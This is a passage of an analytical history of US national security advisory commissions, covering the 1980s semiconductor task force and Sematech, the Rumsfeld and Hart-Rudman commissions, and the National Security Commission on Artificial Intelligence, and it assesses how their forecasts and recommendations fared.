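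The members knew the subject well, and many had a stake in it. Jack Kilby had invented the integrated circuit at Texas Instruments. Two others came from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which some forty chip and computer companies had founded to pay for university research. Lionel Olmer had been executive secretary of the intelligence board that proposed Team B, and had since worked for Motorola and run trade policy at the Commerce Department. The Pentagon had also asked for a group of industry advisers, which included executives from Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. The official who ordered the study stated in advance that its subject was not covered by the law barring government advisers from working on matters in which they have a financial stake.

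The task force began with market shares. It distinguished merchant producers, which sold chips to other companies, from captive producers such as IBM, which made chips mainly for their own products. Defense contractors bought mostly from the merchants.

| | American share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, merchant producers only | Nearly 60% in 1975, under 45% in 1986 | 20% in 1975, just over 45% in 1986 |
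| Chips, all producers | 67% in 1975, 50% in 1986 | 25% in 1975, 39% in 1986 |
| Main memory chips (DRAMs), merchant producers only | Near 100%, falling to under 5% in slightly over a decade | Not given |
| Machines for making chips | Over 90% in the early 1970s, under 50% in 1986 | Not given |

Japan had just passed the United States among merchant producers, but the American industry was still clearly ahead when IBM and the other captive producers were included. The United States was losing ground by both measures. The task force published both sets of figures and gave a fair reason for preferring the merchant figures.

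It argued that American forces relied on better technology to offset larger Soviet numbers, and that this advantage came mostly from electronics, which depended on chips. A company could stay at the front of chipmaking only by producing in huge volume, because the sales paid for research and engineers learned from production how to make the next generation. Only the commercial market could absorb that volume, since the military bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value. If American firms lost that market, the Pentagon would lose its domestic supplier, however much it was willing to pay.

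The task force concluded that if the trends continued, American forces would depend on foreign technology for critical capabilities "within the next decade". It admitted that current dependence was modest. In one survey of ten Air Force space systems, only about 3% of chip types were foreign. But one air-to-air missile had 16 foreign components, and losing them could have stopped production for up to 18 months. Japan also supplied all the memory in the Cray supercomputers that intelligence agencies used.

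The task force had less evidence that anyone would cut off the supply. It called Japan "a strong and essential ally" whose interests sometimes differed from America's. In its most plausible scenario, Japanese firms that also built computers would keep their newest chips for themselves and sell American rivals the previous generation. It also feared that chipmaking might move to places where the Soviet Union, about five years behind, could more easily get the technology.

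The members thought Japan had gained its position mainly by setting a long-term goal and bringing government, companies and universities together to reach it. They thought Japanese firms had probably also sold chips below cost, but that unfair trade mattered less. Japanese chipmakers spent about 35% of sales on plant and equipment, against 20% for American merchant producers, and kept investing through slumps. The task force therefore proposed a similar American effort, an institute where competing companies would develop manufacturing methods together. Industry would pay about $250 million to start it, and the Pentagon would add about $200 million a year for five years.

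### Sematech

On March 3, 1987, a Senate subcommittee heard both the experts' warning and the industry's request. The witnesses included Augustine and Robert Noyce, the vice chairman of Intel. Noyce had advised the task force, but the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) lists him as appearing for the chipmakers' trade association.

Some critics agreed that relying on foreign electronics was dangerous but opposed the proposed remedy. One of them, McCarten, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* to the Pentagon acting as the industry's "white knight" and put the cost of the task force's whole package at $2 billion over five years. In September 1987, shortly before lawmakers decided on the funding, the Congressional Budget Office assessed the proposal for them in *The Benefits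 and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*.

Congress agreed to pay about half of what the task force had asked for the institute. Fourteen companies formed the consortium, Sematech, in 1987 with a federal subsidy of $100 million a year. Noyce became its first chief executive. A 1984 law had made such cooperation safer by cutting the damages companies could face in antitrust suits over joint research. Federal funding ended in 1996.

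Congress also created the National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors, which worked from 1989 to 1992 under Ian Ross, the president of Bell Laboratories. The committee argued more on economic than military grounds. It said that chip companies cannot charge for some of the benefits they bring to customers, suppliers and even competitors, so the market will invest too little in the industry. It asked for a coordinated national strategy, including cheaper capital for chip companies.

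The White House adopted few of the committee's proposals. President George H. W. Bush's closest economic advisers opposed any policy that seemed to have the government picking winners. Roland and Shiman repeat a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers: "potato chips, semiconductor chips, what is the difference?" DARPA's director, Craig Fields, lost his job in 1990 in the same dispute over industrial policy. The committee's most lasting contribution was a workshop on what chipmaking would require by the year 2000, which helped the industry begin planning its research with shared technical roadmaps.

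### Why American chipmakers recovered

The American share of the chip market kept falling for a few years after the task force reported, then recovered, and in the early 1990s American companies again sold more chips than Japanese companies. The task force had warned of what would happen if the trends continued, so the recovery leaves open whether the warning helped reverse them.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow 1996) tested part of the case for Sematech by asking how membership had affected companies' own research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies invest too little in research that rivals can copy, and a consortium binds its members to do more of it, so their spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, companies were paying separately for the same work, so their spending should fall once they do it together. Suppose two firms each spend $100 million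 on research, including $20 million on an identical problem. If they solve it together for $20 million, their total spending falls from $200 million to $180 million with no loss to either.

The working-paper version, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, notes that the commitment hypothesis gives the government a reason to subsidize but the sharing hypothesis does not, because companies that save money by cooperating have a good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves.

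A study compared research spending as a share of sales across American chip companies between 1971 and 1993. Sematech members spent less than they otherwise would have, which is consistent with their sharing research. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, which the National Research Council published in 2003, the effect was small and only marginally statistically significant. Comparing members with non-members would also miss any benefit that companies outside the consortium got from buying better machines that Sematech had helped equipment makers build. The result weakens the case for the subsidy, but it does not show that Sematech had no value.

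There are several other explanations for the recovery. The dollar had been very strong in the early 1980s, which made American chips expensive abroad, but the task force noted that recent currency movements had largely removed this disadvantage. In 1986 Japan signed an agreement to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign ones. Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, and South Korean companies took much of the memory business from Japanese ones. American companies also improved the quality of their products.

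The best clue to the recovery is probably the kind of chips that American companies sold. The task force had wrongly expected other chips to follow memory abroad, because memory drove progress in manufacturing. American companies never won back most of the memory market, and their recovery came largely from microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Intel, which had stopped making DRAMs, grew enormously as personal computers spread. In 1987 the task force had rated the United States ahead in microprocessors but losing its lead.

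The American recovery came mainly in chips where design and software mattered more, rather than in memory, where manufacturing counts for most. This favors the growth of the personal computer over better manufacturing methods as the main explanation. The strongest case for crediting Sematech is in chipmaking equipment, where it spent much of its effort and American companies also regained ground.

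The concern about supply came back after the rivalry with Japan faded. Later Defense Science Board panels took it up in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) and, after the pandemic disrupted deliveries, in *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority*. By then many leading American chip companies designed their products at home and had them made in Asia, so a large market share no longer meant that the factories were in the United States.

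## The Rumsfeld and Hart-Rudman commissions, 1998 to 2002

By the mid-1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, Japan's boom had ended, and the missiles that worried many members of Congress belonged to much poorer countries. North Korea, Iran and Iraq all had programs that grew out of the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile. Many Republicans wanted a national defense system that could shoot down a few incoming warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited such a system, so their case depended heavily on how soon one of these countries could hit an American city.

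Two bipartisan commissions examined American vulnerability in these years. Donald Rumsfeld's commission warned about missiles, and within four years its supporters had most of what they wanted. The commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of attacks on American soil, but hardly anyone in power listened until September 11, 2001.

### The estimate that angered Congress

In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, the intelligence agencies judged that no country outside the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile within 15 years that could threaten "the contiguous 48 states or Canada". Davis (1996), in *Foreign Missile Threats*, reported for Congress's auditors that the analysts had stated this with complete certainty while admitting gaps in what they knew. Two estimates from 1993 had reached compatible conclusions, but with more evidence and more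 attention to unlikely dangers.

Some members of Congress went further and argued that the Clinton administration had influenced the estimate to justify its reluctance to build defenses early, according to the Arms Control Association. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* makes the milder charge that the administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer.

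Congress ordered an independent review, led by Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence. His panel's report, in the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), cleared the analysts of political bias and called unsupported accusations against them irresponsible. But the panel criticized them for rushing the estimate and said that leaving out Alaska and Hawaii was "foolish from every possible perspective".

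But the panel also thought the analysts could have made a stronger case. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. Every country that had built a multistage long-range missile had tested it in flight, usually for years, and American sensors would detect such tests. The panel unanimously judged that a homegrown ICBM threat from the Third World was unlikely before 2010, even with foreign help.

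### Nine members and one question

The defense law that ordered the Gates review also created a second panel, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States. According to *What we did* (Garwin, 1998), Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of its nine members and Democratic leaders nominated three. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, then appointed all nine.

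Rumsfeld, the chairman, had been President Ford's defense secretary when Team B did its work, and Paul Wolfowitz had sat on Team B. James Woolsey had run the CIA under Clinton. The Democratic choices were Barry Blechman, a defense analyst; Lee Butler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces; and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on weapons since 1950 and doubted that national missile defenses would work.

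The law required officials to cooperate fully, and they did. The commissioners heard hundreds of briefings and had access to some of the government's most closely held programs. They first met on January 14, 1998, and delivered a 307-page secret report on July 15. The public got a 27-page summary with attachments.

All nine commissioners signed the report without a dissenting footnote. Garwin credits Rumsfeld, whom he had not known before, with running the group fairly and making every member agree to every word. But Congress had also made agreement easier by asking only about the threat, so members who disagreed about missile defense could still accept the same description of North Korea.

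### What a country could do

Intelligence analysts had usually used what they knew of a country's missile program to estimate how far it was likely to get. The Rumsfeld Commission asked how soon the country could first fly a long-range missile if its government was determined to build one, funded the work and made good use of foreign help. Its members looked at what remained to be done and at signs of effort, such as imported technology and the speed of construction.

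The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) concedes that its method went "beyond what the hard evidence at hand unequivocally supports". The members defended the method by arguing that analysts who kept to what they knew had run two to eight years behind the real programs. Their best example was the North Korean No Dong, a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometers. American analysts had expected any country to conduct a regular series of tests before putting a missile into service, but North Korea had deployed the No Dong after what seemed to be a single flight in 1993.

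A forecast of what could happen and a forecast of what is likely can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct. Suppose a determined government needs five things to build a working ICBM: engines, stages that separate cleanly, guidance, a warhead that survives reentry, and steady funding. If it has a 70% chance of getting each one on schedule, independently of the others, it could have the missile on time, but the chance that it will is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%.

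Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, two MIT physicists quoted by PBS, complained that the commission had studied which threats were possible and "did not assess what threats are likely". Garwin largely agreed with their reading of the report. He wrote that its differences with the 1995 estimate were "more apparent than real", because the commission had never claimed that the missiles *would* appear within five years.

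But some of the differences were real. The 1995 analysts had expected to see signs of a new ICBM program 7 to 15 years before deployment, and the commission thought this far too optimistic. The analysts had called foreign assistance a "wild card", while the commission treated it as a certainty. They had also dismissed the launch of shorter-range missiles from ships, which the commission took seriously, as the Gates panel had before it.

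### Five years from a decision

*Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* opens with the commission's best-known claim, that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction" on American territory "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the necessary missiles. The estimate for Iraq was ten years. The commission added that for several of those years, the United States might not know that a country had made the decision.

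The summary also makes a weaker claim, that a country with a good Scud-based industry could *first fly* a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to. A country that has flown such a missile once is still far from having a weapon that can destroy a city. The commission claimed only that Iran could demonstrate a missile of ICBM range in that time, "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made".

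The commission's forecast was very hard to disprove because it counted five years from a decision that Iran could make in secret. If Iran had decided in 1995, its missile was due in 2000. If it decided in 2015, the missile was due in 2020, and if it never decided to build one, none was due. The forecast could be proved wrong only if a government clearly decided to build a missile and then took much longer than predicted.

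Yet the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were "even now" pursuing the means to do it. Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, argues that this gave readers a strong impression that both countries' timelines had already begun. He was hardly neutral, having worked on missile proliferation in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which took a calmer view than the other agencies, but the commission's wording supports him on this point.

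In a letter to members of Congress on the day the report came out, Tenet (1998) said that the two sides disagreed more about when particular threats would arrive than about whether the danger was serious. His analysts had already noted that a country could buy a complete ICBM and deploy it within months or a few years, but they had judged this unlikely. He stood by that judgment, though he promised to have teams look for shortcuts that a missile program might take.

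### From the North Korean launch to the end of the ABM Treaty

On August 31, 1998, just over six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, to try to put a small satellite into orbit. The third stage failed. The National Intelligence Council acknowledged in *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) that American analysts hadn't known about the third stage, so the launch bore out what the commission had said about surprise.

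The Taepo Dong-1 test was weaker evidence of a threat to American cities. A converted version of the missile might have carried a very light load to the United States, but not one as heavy as an early nuclear warhead, and North Korea had not shown that any warhead it built could survive reentry. Thielmann recalls that critics called the imagined weapon the "golf ball of death".

Like Sputnik in 1957, the launch drew attention to a panel's warning and seemed to confirm it. This time the panel's admirers controlled Congress. The House National Security Committee's *Unveiling the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) presented the report as "A Wake-up Call for All Americans". In 1999 Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act and President Clinton signed it. At a hearing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (2000), Senator Thad Cochran said that under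 the act the United States would deploy, as soon as technologically possible, a system effective against a limited missile attack.

Garwin was dismayed to see the report used this way, and he said so in the New York Times. A country able to build an ICBM could also hide its warhead inside a large balloon of aluminized plastic that would inflate in space, and an interceptor would probably hit the balloon and miss the warhead. He estimated that a balloon 100 feet across would weigh only about 30 kilograms. Germ weapons could separate into many small bomblets soon after launch, and the planned system could not detect a short-range missile coming from a ship. He wanted the report regarded as neutral on missile defense, but even a neutral description of the threat gave opponents of missile defense little support.

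The intelligence agencies changed their standards too. The September 1999 NIE, which looked ahead to 2015, rated it most likely that North Korea would join Russia and China as an ICBM threat to the United States. It called a threat from Iran probable and one from Iraq possible. Joseph Cirincione, a former congressional staff member then at the Carnegie Endowment, traced almost all of the difference from earlier estimates to three new rules. As Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Ballistic Missile Threat*, told the Senate:

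- The analysts gave much more prominence to what countries "could" do.
- They counted a missile that could reach any of the 50 states. From Seattle to the western tip of the Aleutians is about 5,000 kilometers, so a missile could now count as a threat with a far shorter range.
- They dated a threat from the first flight test instead of from deployment. Earlier estimates had put five years between the two.

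There is a case for each rule. Alaska and Hawaii are states, and the Gates panel had already criticized the analysts for leaving them out. A government that wants to frighten Washington may need only one tested missile. The evidence on testing was mixed. North Korea had deployed the No Dong after one flight, while India had still not put its Agni missile into production six years after a 1994 test. But anyone who compared the 1995 and 1999 estimates would have seen a threat approaching quickly, although most of the change came from the new rules.

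The published summary records some analysts' objection that the emphasis on "could" gave too much credence to implausible developments. Meanwhile the largest threat was shrinking. Cirincione counted 9,540 Soviet warheads on long-range missiles in the 1980s and fewer than 5,200 Russian ones in 2000.

In 2000 Clinton put off a decision on deploying missile defenses. George W. Bush, who had campaigned for them, took office in January 2001 and made Rumsfeld his secretary of defense and Wolfowitz the deputy secretary. In December 2001 Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Thielmann blames the report and the North Korean launch together for the treaty's end and for tens of billions of dollars in missile defense spending. Bush might well have withdrawn without either, but the report made the move much easier to defend. Rumsfeld,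 who had chaired the commission, also ran the department that carried out the policy, an advantage few commissions have.

### How the missile forecasts fared

North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles in September 1999 while the United States eased sanctions. It first launched the larger Taepo Dong-2 in July 2006, and the missile failed within a minute. Under Kim Jong Un, it tested ICBMs three times in 2017, in July and November. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) says North Korea has successfully tested missiles that can reach the whole United States. The agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and Iran had none, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea could have 50 long-range missiles by 2035* (2025).

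| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 NIE: no new country able to threaten the 48 contiguous states by 2010 | None could |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998: North Korea and Iran within about five years of a decision | North Korea's first successful ICBM test came 19 years after the report; Iran had no ICBM in 2025 |
| 1999 NIE: a Taepo Dong-2 test probably that year | The first test came in 2006 and failed |
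| 1999 NIE: by 2015, ICBM threats most likely from North Korea, probably from Iran, possibly from Iraq | North Korea put a satellite in orbit in 2012 but tested no ICBM until 2017; Iran and Iraq tested none |
| State Department intelligence bureau, 2001: only North Korea could threaten the US homeland by 2010, and only if it resumed testing | It resumed testing in 2006 and had no working ICBM by 2010 |

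When Thielmann judged the commission on its fifth anniversary, in 2003, no emerging missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about these governments' intentions, how fast they could work, or both. On his reading, North Korea missed the deadline by 14 years.

Counting from Kim Jong Un's rise to power at the end of 2011 is a weak defense of the commission's forecast, although he pushed the missile program hard and had an ICBM in under six years, close to what the commission said. This defense infers the date of the decision from the date of the missile. It also overlooks that the forecast was about what North Korea could do with the industry it had in 1998, and by 2012 its engineers had another 14 years of experience. The pause in testing is a better defense, since talks with Washington may have slowed the program,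 but 11 years still passed between the end of the pause and the first ICBM.

The commission's forecast for Iran is harder to defend. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could turn its space rockets into a "militarily-viable" ICBM by 2035 if its government chose to. The commission had also forecast what Iran could do if it chose to, but it allowed five years rather than up to ten, and Iran's rocketry was much less advanced in 1998. The two forecasts aren't exactly comparable, because the commission meant a demonstration flight and the agency meant a usable weapon. Still, if ten years was a fair figure in 2025, five was probably too short in 1998.

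American officials were still making the conditional warning in 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*, the intelligence agencies' threat assessment that year repeated the 2035 date in describing Iran's position before Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation in the Middle East. In October, President Trump told an election rally in Mississippi that Iran could target Europe and American cities, as reported in Daily Pakistan's *Trump warns Iran could Target Europe, US Cities* (2026).

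The estimate that Congress had strongly objected to proved correct on its own terms and dates. It had still expressed too much confidence, and the North Korean pause, which analysts could not have foreseen, may have helped it prove correct. The commission was right that foreign help was common and that secretive governments would surprise American analysts. None of its quicker routes to a missile threat, such as a launch from a ship or the transfer of a complete missile, had occurred by 2003.

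### The Hart-Rudman warning

The Defense Department chartered the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century in 1998 to consider American security over the next 25 years. Its 14 members reported in three stages between September 1999 and early 2001. The co-chairs were Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. Two other members, Norman Augustine and Lionel Olmer, had served on the Pentagon's task force on semiconductors in the 1980s.

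In its first report, the Hart-Rudman commission wrote that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, and that military superiority would not fully protect them. Unlike Rumsfeld's group, the commission said what was *likely*. It named no enemy and allowed 25 years, which made the forecast less risky than it sounds now. Bombers had already attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, though neither attack killed people on the scale the commission had in mind.

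In its final report, the Hart-Rudman commission wrote that only a weapon of mass destruction going off in an American city would be more dangerous than failing to manage science, technology and education well over the next 25 years. The members thought the weakness of American research and schooling was a greater threat than any conventional war they could imagine. Like the chip task force, they thought American power depended on the country's lead in technology, and they feared it was no longer training enough people to keep that lead.

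The Hart-Rudman commission made proposals on both dangers. It recommended a new National Homeland Security Agency that would absorb the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol, which were spread across separate parts of the government. It also called for doubling federal spending on research and development by 2010 and for a new education law to pay for more scientists, engineers and teachers of science and mathematics.

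The Hart-Rudman commission's recommendations had almost no effect at first. President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to hear a briefing on them, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), in which four scholars discuss political scientist Jordan Tama's book on national security commissions. One of the reviewers, Loch Johnson, notes that the New York Times published no articles on the commission's warnings when they came out in January 2001. In March, Republican congressman Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency the commission had recommended, but it made no progress.

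### What the attacks changed

Al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, about two years after the Hart-Rudman commission's first report and eight months after its last. The hijackers had no weapons of mass destruction, which had worried the commission most, but its central claim had come true early in the 25-year period it covered.

Bush at first resisted a new department and opened an office in the White House instead. In June 2002 he changed his mind, and in November Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. It took in all four agencies on the commission's list and many others. Tama, who found that commissions have more influence after a crisis, argues that the department might not exist if the commission had not first proposed it. Erik Dahl, another reviewer, usually doubts that commissions change much, but suggests that this one gave policymakers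 an idea they could turn to when they needed one. The Truman administration had used NSC 68 in much the same way once the Korean War began.

Congress would probably have reorganized something after such an attack anyway. The best evidence for the commission's influence is that the core of the department closely matched the commission's plan and that Thornberry's bill came before the attacks. Tama does not assess whether the department was a good idea. He counts a commission as successful if the government adopts its proposals, even if they turn out badly.

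Some critics thought the country had worried about the wrong weapon in the years before September 11. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2002) blamed partisan attacks on the intelligence estimates, and the two panels that Rumsfeld chaired, for misdirecting national security resources. The intelligence agencies had listed ways to attack the United States that were cheaper and more reliable than an ICBM, but the list came near the end of the 1999 estimate, where few readers would have noticed it. It's much less clear that moving money out of missile defense would have stopped the hijackers, who got through because of failures in intelligence and airport screening that cost comparatively little to fix.

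The September 11 attacks gave Congress an obvious reason to guard airports and borders, but no particular reason to adopt the proposals on science, such as training physics teachers. Federal research spending rose over the following years, with much of the increase going to weapons development, but it fell short of the proposed doubling by 2010.

In 2005 Augustine tried again, leading a National Academies committee that asked Congress to raise spending on basic research by 10% a year for seven years. The total increase would be 95%, close to the doubling his earlier commission had wanted. This time the rivals were economic and included China and India. In 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, which set the budgets of three science agencies on a path toward doubling, but in the following years it gave them less money than the act authorized.

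## The National Security Commission on AI and the laws that followed, 2018 to 2025

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The following summer Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, which nearly always passes. Congress asked the commission for advice on how to develop AI for the country's security and defense. Its subjects included research funding, the workforce, foreign competition, ethics and the risks of military use.

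The commission originally had $10 million and 22 months to do its work, and the law contained five definitions of AI, according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019). Congress wanted a first report by February 2019 and the work finished by October 2020, but the members only started in the spring of 2019. They delivered their final report in March 2021, and the commission closed that October.

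### Who chose the members

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had fifteen members. President Trump's secretaries of defense and commerce chose three, and the senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose the other twelve.

Mac Thornberry, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, picked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for the commission, and Schmidt became its chair. A Senate Democrat picked Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who became vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby came from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of the CIA, and Gilman Louie had founded it. Most of the remaining seats went to scientists, university people and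 former officials. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* points out that no member came from a privacy or civil rights group.

### China within a decade

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* states its central threat claim in the executive summary, that China has "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". All fifteen members voted for the report, according to a commission release carried by Datanami.

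The sentence makes claims about China's capability and intention and sets a deadline. The commission had better evidence of intention than most panels have had, because Beijing had published its ambition. The capability claim and the deadline are almost impossible to disprove, because they come with the condition "if current trends do not change". If the prediction fails, the commission can say that trends changed, just as a panel that warned "unless we act" can say that the country acted.

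Schmidt and Work made a firmer claim about the present in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calling China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", though they offered no measure of a peer. The commission sent Congress its early recommendations on foreign threats in a classified annex, so the public could not see all of its evidence, as with the Gaither report.

Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told two House subcommittees that AI was expanding "the window of vulnerability" the country had already entered. Politicians had used that phrase around 1980 to warn of a danger to American missile silos, but the danger never existed. The commissioners used it more broadly, for a threat to the technological lead that the United States had held since the Second World War.

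The commission's findings about the American government were better supported, as the Gaither panel's findings about American bombers had been. It wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were far from "AI-ready" and had to be ready by 2025. The Pentagon would first need shared computing infrastructure, staff who understood software, and faster ways to buy software, followed by new ways of fighting, performance goals and a design for a joint network. Pentagon officials could check this assessment, and at least one agreed with it. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said that an integrated, AI-driven fighting force "still eludes us", Defense Daily reported.

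Schmidt and Work opened their letter with a dilemma they credited to Henry Kissinger, in which leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least and have often lost it by the time they know enough. The problem is real, and the British MAUD Committee faced a version of it in 1941, when nobody could test a small atomic bomb. But the same reasoning would justify acting on any early warning, including the false one about the missile gap, so a government that accepts it still needs a way to tell good warnings from bad ones.

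### A bill of more than $170 billion

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. They called the research money "a modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. The full list of proposals is in an appendix. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorts it by agency and puts the total at more than $170 billion over several years. The table gives the largest items and two very small ones.

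| Proposal | Total, all years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | 62 |
| National Technology Foundation | 51 |
| Grants for chip factories | 15 |
| Chip research and packaging | 14 |
| Computing for the intelligence agencies | 10 |
| A second National Defense Education Act | 8.2 |
| Pentagon research and development | 8 |
| Digital Service Academy | 0.04 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | 0.002 |

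The research figure comes from doubling the budget every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Those five annual budgets total $62 billion, well above the $40 billion in the letter, and Schmidt and Work did not explain the difference.

The commission had made a much better case for a smaller sum a year earlier. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it reported that federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7% in five years while tenure-track positions in the field had grown by 118%. Funding per position had therefore fallen by almost half, and the commission asked the government to double the budget, which would have roughly restored it. The 2021 target was sixteen times as high. It rests on the claim about China, because a shortage of grants for professors can't justify that much.

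Schmidt and Work told Congress that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy" or worry about deficits. Their model was President Eisenhower, who had committed $10 billion to the interstate highways in 1956. He was an odd choice, since a year later he declined to fund most of what the Gaither panel wanted. Federal Budget IQ called the commission's figures "aspirational", which was about right, since research spending never came near the doubling path the commission had proposed.

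### How a memo became law

The commission got more of its recommendations into law before its final report than most panels do afterwards. Its members decided early that "holding thoughts and ideas in abeyance" until 2021 would not serve the country, so they began sending Congress recommendations every quarter. They released the first batch in March 2020, just after the president's budget request, when lawmakers were starting to write the spending and defense bills for 2021.

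The memo had seven parts, and each could stand alone, so a committee could take the section on hiring and ignore the one on 5G networks. One appendix listed the funding, and another contained legislative language, so a congressional aide who liked an idea did not have to draft the text.

The commission also had ties to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA. The senior Republican and Democrat on both committees had each picked one commissioner, and two of those picks were Schmidt and Work. While the commission was still at work, commissioners testified to the House subcommittee that dealt with emerging military technology, according to a House Armed Services Committee transcript.

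The Pentagon had set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Groen later ran, to spread AI through the armed forces. The commission recommended that the center's director report directly to the secretary of defense, because it thought only pressure from the top would overcome the department's habits. The armed services committees put a version of this into the bill. When the House debated the bill on December 8, 2020, one member said it carried out provisions from a "defense policy board led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work" (Congressional Record, 2020). President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day.

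Under the new law the director reported to the deputy secretary, one step lower than the commission had recommended. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new office for data and AI.

Other proposals that became law were about as modest. The commission had suggested testing recruits for computational thinking and teaching personnel officers enough about AI to hire for it. The 2021 act included both, along with a task force on a national research resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for scientists who can't afford their own. The task force led to a pilot, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024.

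### The academy that Congress liked

The Digital Service Academy did worse, though it was one of the commission's best-known ideas. It would have been a degree-granting university that trained civil servants in technology, much as West Point trains army officers. Defense One (2021) reported that the commissioners saw interest in Congress. At the March 2021 hearing, members spent much of their time on the talent shortage and the academy, but did not ask directly about the commission's overall funding request.

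Congress never founded the digital service academy that the commission proposed. The defense act for 2023 created a Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but this is a scholarship program for students at existing colleges. Cost can't be the whole explanation, since the commission asked for only $40 million to start the academy. The commission also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body under the vice president that would have cost $2 million, but no president set it up.

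The contrast with the AI center suggests why. Moving a Pentagon official up the organization chart takes one paragraph in a bill that the armed services committees already control. A new civilian university needs a campus, teachers, accreditation and yearly funding, and several committees would have had a say in it. The commission had drafted text for its final proposals too, but that helped little with a proposal that no single committee could pass.

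### Nineteen recommendations, or 190 laws

When the commission closed, it said that "over 19" of its recommendations were in the defense act for 2021 and that Congress was considering others, as ExecutiveGov (2021) reported. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the newsletter The Batch, gives a much larger number. It says the commission's recommendations entered "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, and credits this to the magazine Wired.

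The figure of 190 laws can't be right. The defense act that President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was only the 81st public law of the Congress that had convened that January. A few dozen bills left over from the previous Congress also became law in the first days of the year, but the total for all subjects is well short of 190. The better-sourced figure is 19, which the same newsletter item attributes to Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, for the 2021 defense act. Somebody may have added a zero to it, or counted clauses in bills as laws.

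The count is the commission's own, and nobody outside seems to have checked it against the act. It gives a change to an aptitude test the same weight as a national task force. Another panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), counted 25 of its recommendations in the same act, so the AI commission succeeded partly because the year was a good one for commissions.

No comparable count exists for the final report. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, later told senators that Congress had passed "many of our legislative recommendations into law", but he gave no number. He named Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich as the leaders of the effort.

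### Chips and export controls

The laws that came with substantial funding are harder to credit to the commission. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, $13 billion for research and related programs, and a 25% tax credit for investment. The grant total is close to the commission's $35 billion figure, but the *CHIPS for America Act*, a bill with a tax credit for chipmakers, dates from June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and the defense act for 2021 had already authorized the grants without funding them. A summary by the chipmakers' trade association (SIA, 2024) traces the law to the first Trump administration, and its account does not rely on the commission.

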